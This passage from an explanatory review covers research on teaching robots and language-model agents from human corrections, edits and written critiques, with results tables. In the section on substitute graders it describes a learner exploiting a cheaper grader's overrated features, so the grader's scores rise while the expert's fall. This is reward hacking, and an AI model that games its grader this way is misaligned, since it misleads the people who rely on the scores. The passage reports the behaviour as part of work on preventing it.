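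A precise path is also hard to describe in words. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people draw the path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small model turns this input into a movement, and the robot's policy refines it. After two or three rounds of training on the guided attempts, average success on three tasks rose by 15.5 per cent, and interventions per attempt fell from 2.86 to 1.60. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress as experienced users, though they had to intervene more often.

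Zou and colleagues also compared two sets of 20 successful attempts as training data. The set chosen at random made the robot's movements jerkier and produced a worse policy than the set chosen to resemble expert demonstrations. This supports the explanation for RT-2's decline, because even corrections that lead to success can be bad examples to copy. The study didn't test correcting the robot by remote control, so it doesn't show which method takes less of the teacher's time.

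### When the action is text

The actions of a language model that writes a document are words. If a person changes "We demonstrate" to "We show" in its draft, they have replaced the agent's action with a better one, just as they would by taking over a robot arm. The two channels in games differed in medium, but an edit and a message to a writing agent are both written in language, so they differ mainly in how broadly they apply. The edit fixes one phrase in one draft, while the message "use simple wording" applies to every draft that follows.

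Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, recorded how 30 people with relevant experience worked with such an agent. Half of them wrote abstracts for research papers and half made data visualisations, with 20 tasks each. Both groups could send messages, edit the agent's files, change its plan and revise the list of criteria for a good result. The writing group could also leave comments in the text, and the visualisation group could drag parts of a figure, which the program translated into code changes.

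To find out what the edits added, the researchers used the records of five people in each field whose agent hadn't adapted while they worked. A language model read the records of earlier tasks and wrote down preferences and procedures for the agent to follow. In one version it read everything the person had done, and in the other only the messages. The agent then attempted the next task alone, and a language model graded the result against that person's final criteria:

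| What the agent learned from | Writing | Data visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8% | 66.4% |
| Messages only | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| Messages, edits and all other actions | 84.9% | 75.6% |

The full record scored 3.0 percentage points higher than messages alone in writing and 7.6 points higher in visualisation. Messages alone produced only about a quarter of the total gain in writing and a sixth in visualisation.

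The safest conclusion from this comparison is that an agent that reads only the chat misses useful information. The comparison doesn't show that edits teach more than messages. Everyone had all the channels available, so a person who had just fixed a title had no reason to write a message about it. People who could only send messages would probably have explained more. The grading also favours the full record, because the program updated the criteria from everything people did, including their edits and their direct changes to the criteria. The "other actions" include plenty of language, such as comments in the text. There were also just five people per field, and the comparison had no significance test.

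The language model first turned the edits into general statements, such as that the user prefers simple wording, much as *OopsieRecover* turns a takeover into a rule. The agent used these statements instead of copying the edits directly. This approach worked best for preferences that are easy to state. Writing agents that adapted during the work learned more than 70 per cent of what people wanted in formatting and terminology, but only 42 to 43 per cent of what they wanted in framing the research problem and choosing specific details. Human players had similar difficulty in games that required skills no message could fully explain.

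Wang and colleagues also trained some agents' weights to make the version the person finally accepted more likely than the agent's first attempt. In early tests, this worked better than REINFORCE with a score as the reward, because the agents rarely produced anything that scored well. A person's example gave them something to learn from, as in the key-and-door game.

### Comments that train a substitute grader

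Expert comments can also improve the reward itself. Reinforcement learning on short stories might need scores for more than 100,000 attempts, far more than an expert could read. A cheaper model can score them instead, but training soon leads the agent to write more of whatever that model overrates. The model's scores then keep rising while the expert's scores start to fall.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) updates the substitute grader during training. The learner trains on the grader's scores for a while, the expert comments on a sample of the learner's latest work, the program uses the comments to improve the grader, and training continues. The "expert" in the tests was a stronger language model that wrote a detailed critique and then a score. One learner, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. The other, Claude Haiku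 4.5, planned experiments for AI safety research.

They measured success as the share of the gap closed:

(score reached − starting score) / (score after training on the expert directly − starting score)

Training on the expert's own scores raised the story score by 39 points out of 100, so closing 35 per cent of the gap means gaining about 14 points. They tried two ways to use the comments. In one, a language model compared ten expert critiques with the grader's own and wrote scoring guidelines for the grader's prompt. In the other, the grader trained on the critiques until it could write similar ones:

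| Substitute grader | Gap closed, stories | Gap closed, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Guidelines in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on the critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, the grader did no better with the guidelines than without them. Training the grader worked in both tasks but needed thousands of critiques, because training on a small number made its scores agree less with the expert's. The guidelines for stories also used about 3,000 expert samples in total, but most of these were for choosing between sets of guidelines and checking when to stop training, not for creating the guidelines.

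The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained only on the expert's numbers became unreliable within 200 training steps after each update, although it had as many samples as the best grader trained on critiques. In another test, critiques worked as well without scores as with them. This fits the earlier results in which comments taught language models more than a score alone. The expert never rewrote a story, so these tests don't compare comments with edits.

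Which stories the expert read also mattered. When the researchers restarted the learner from the beginning, a grader trained only on its earliest stories couldn't close the whole gap, but graders that had also seen later stories could. DAgger relies on the same principle.

The tests cover two tasks with one or two runs per method. A model can easily produce thousands of critiques, but a human expert who took ten minutes per story would need 500 hours for the 3,000 samples behind the guidelines and about 1,250 hours for the roughly 7,500 behind the trained grader that used the fewest samples. Scoring every story directly would take about 25,000 hours.
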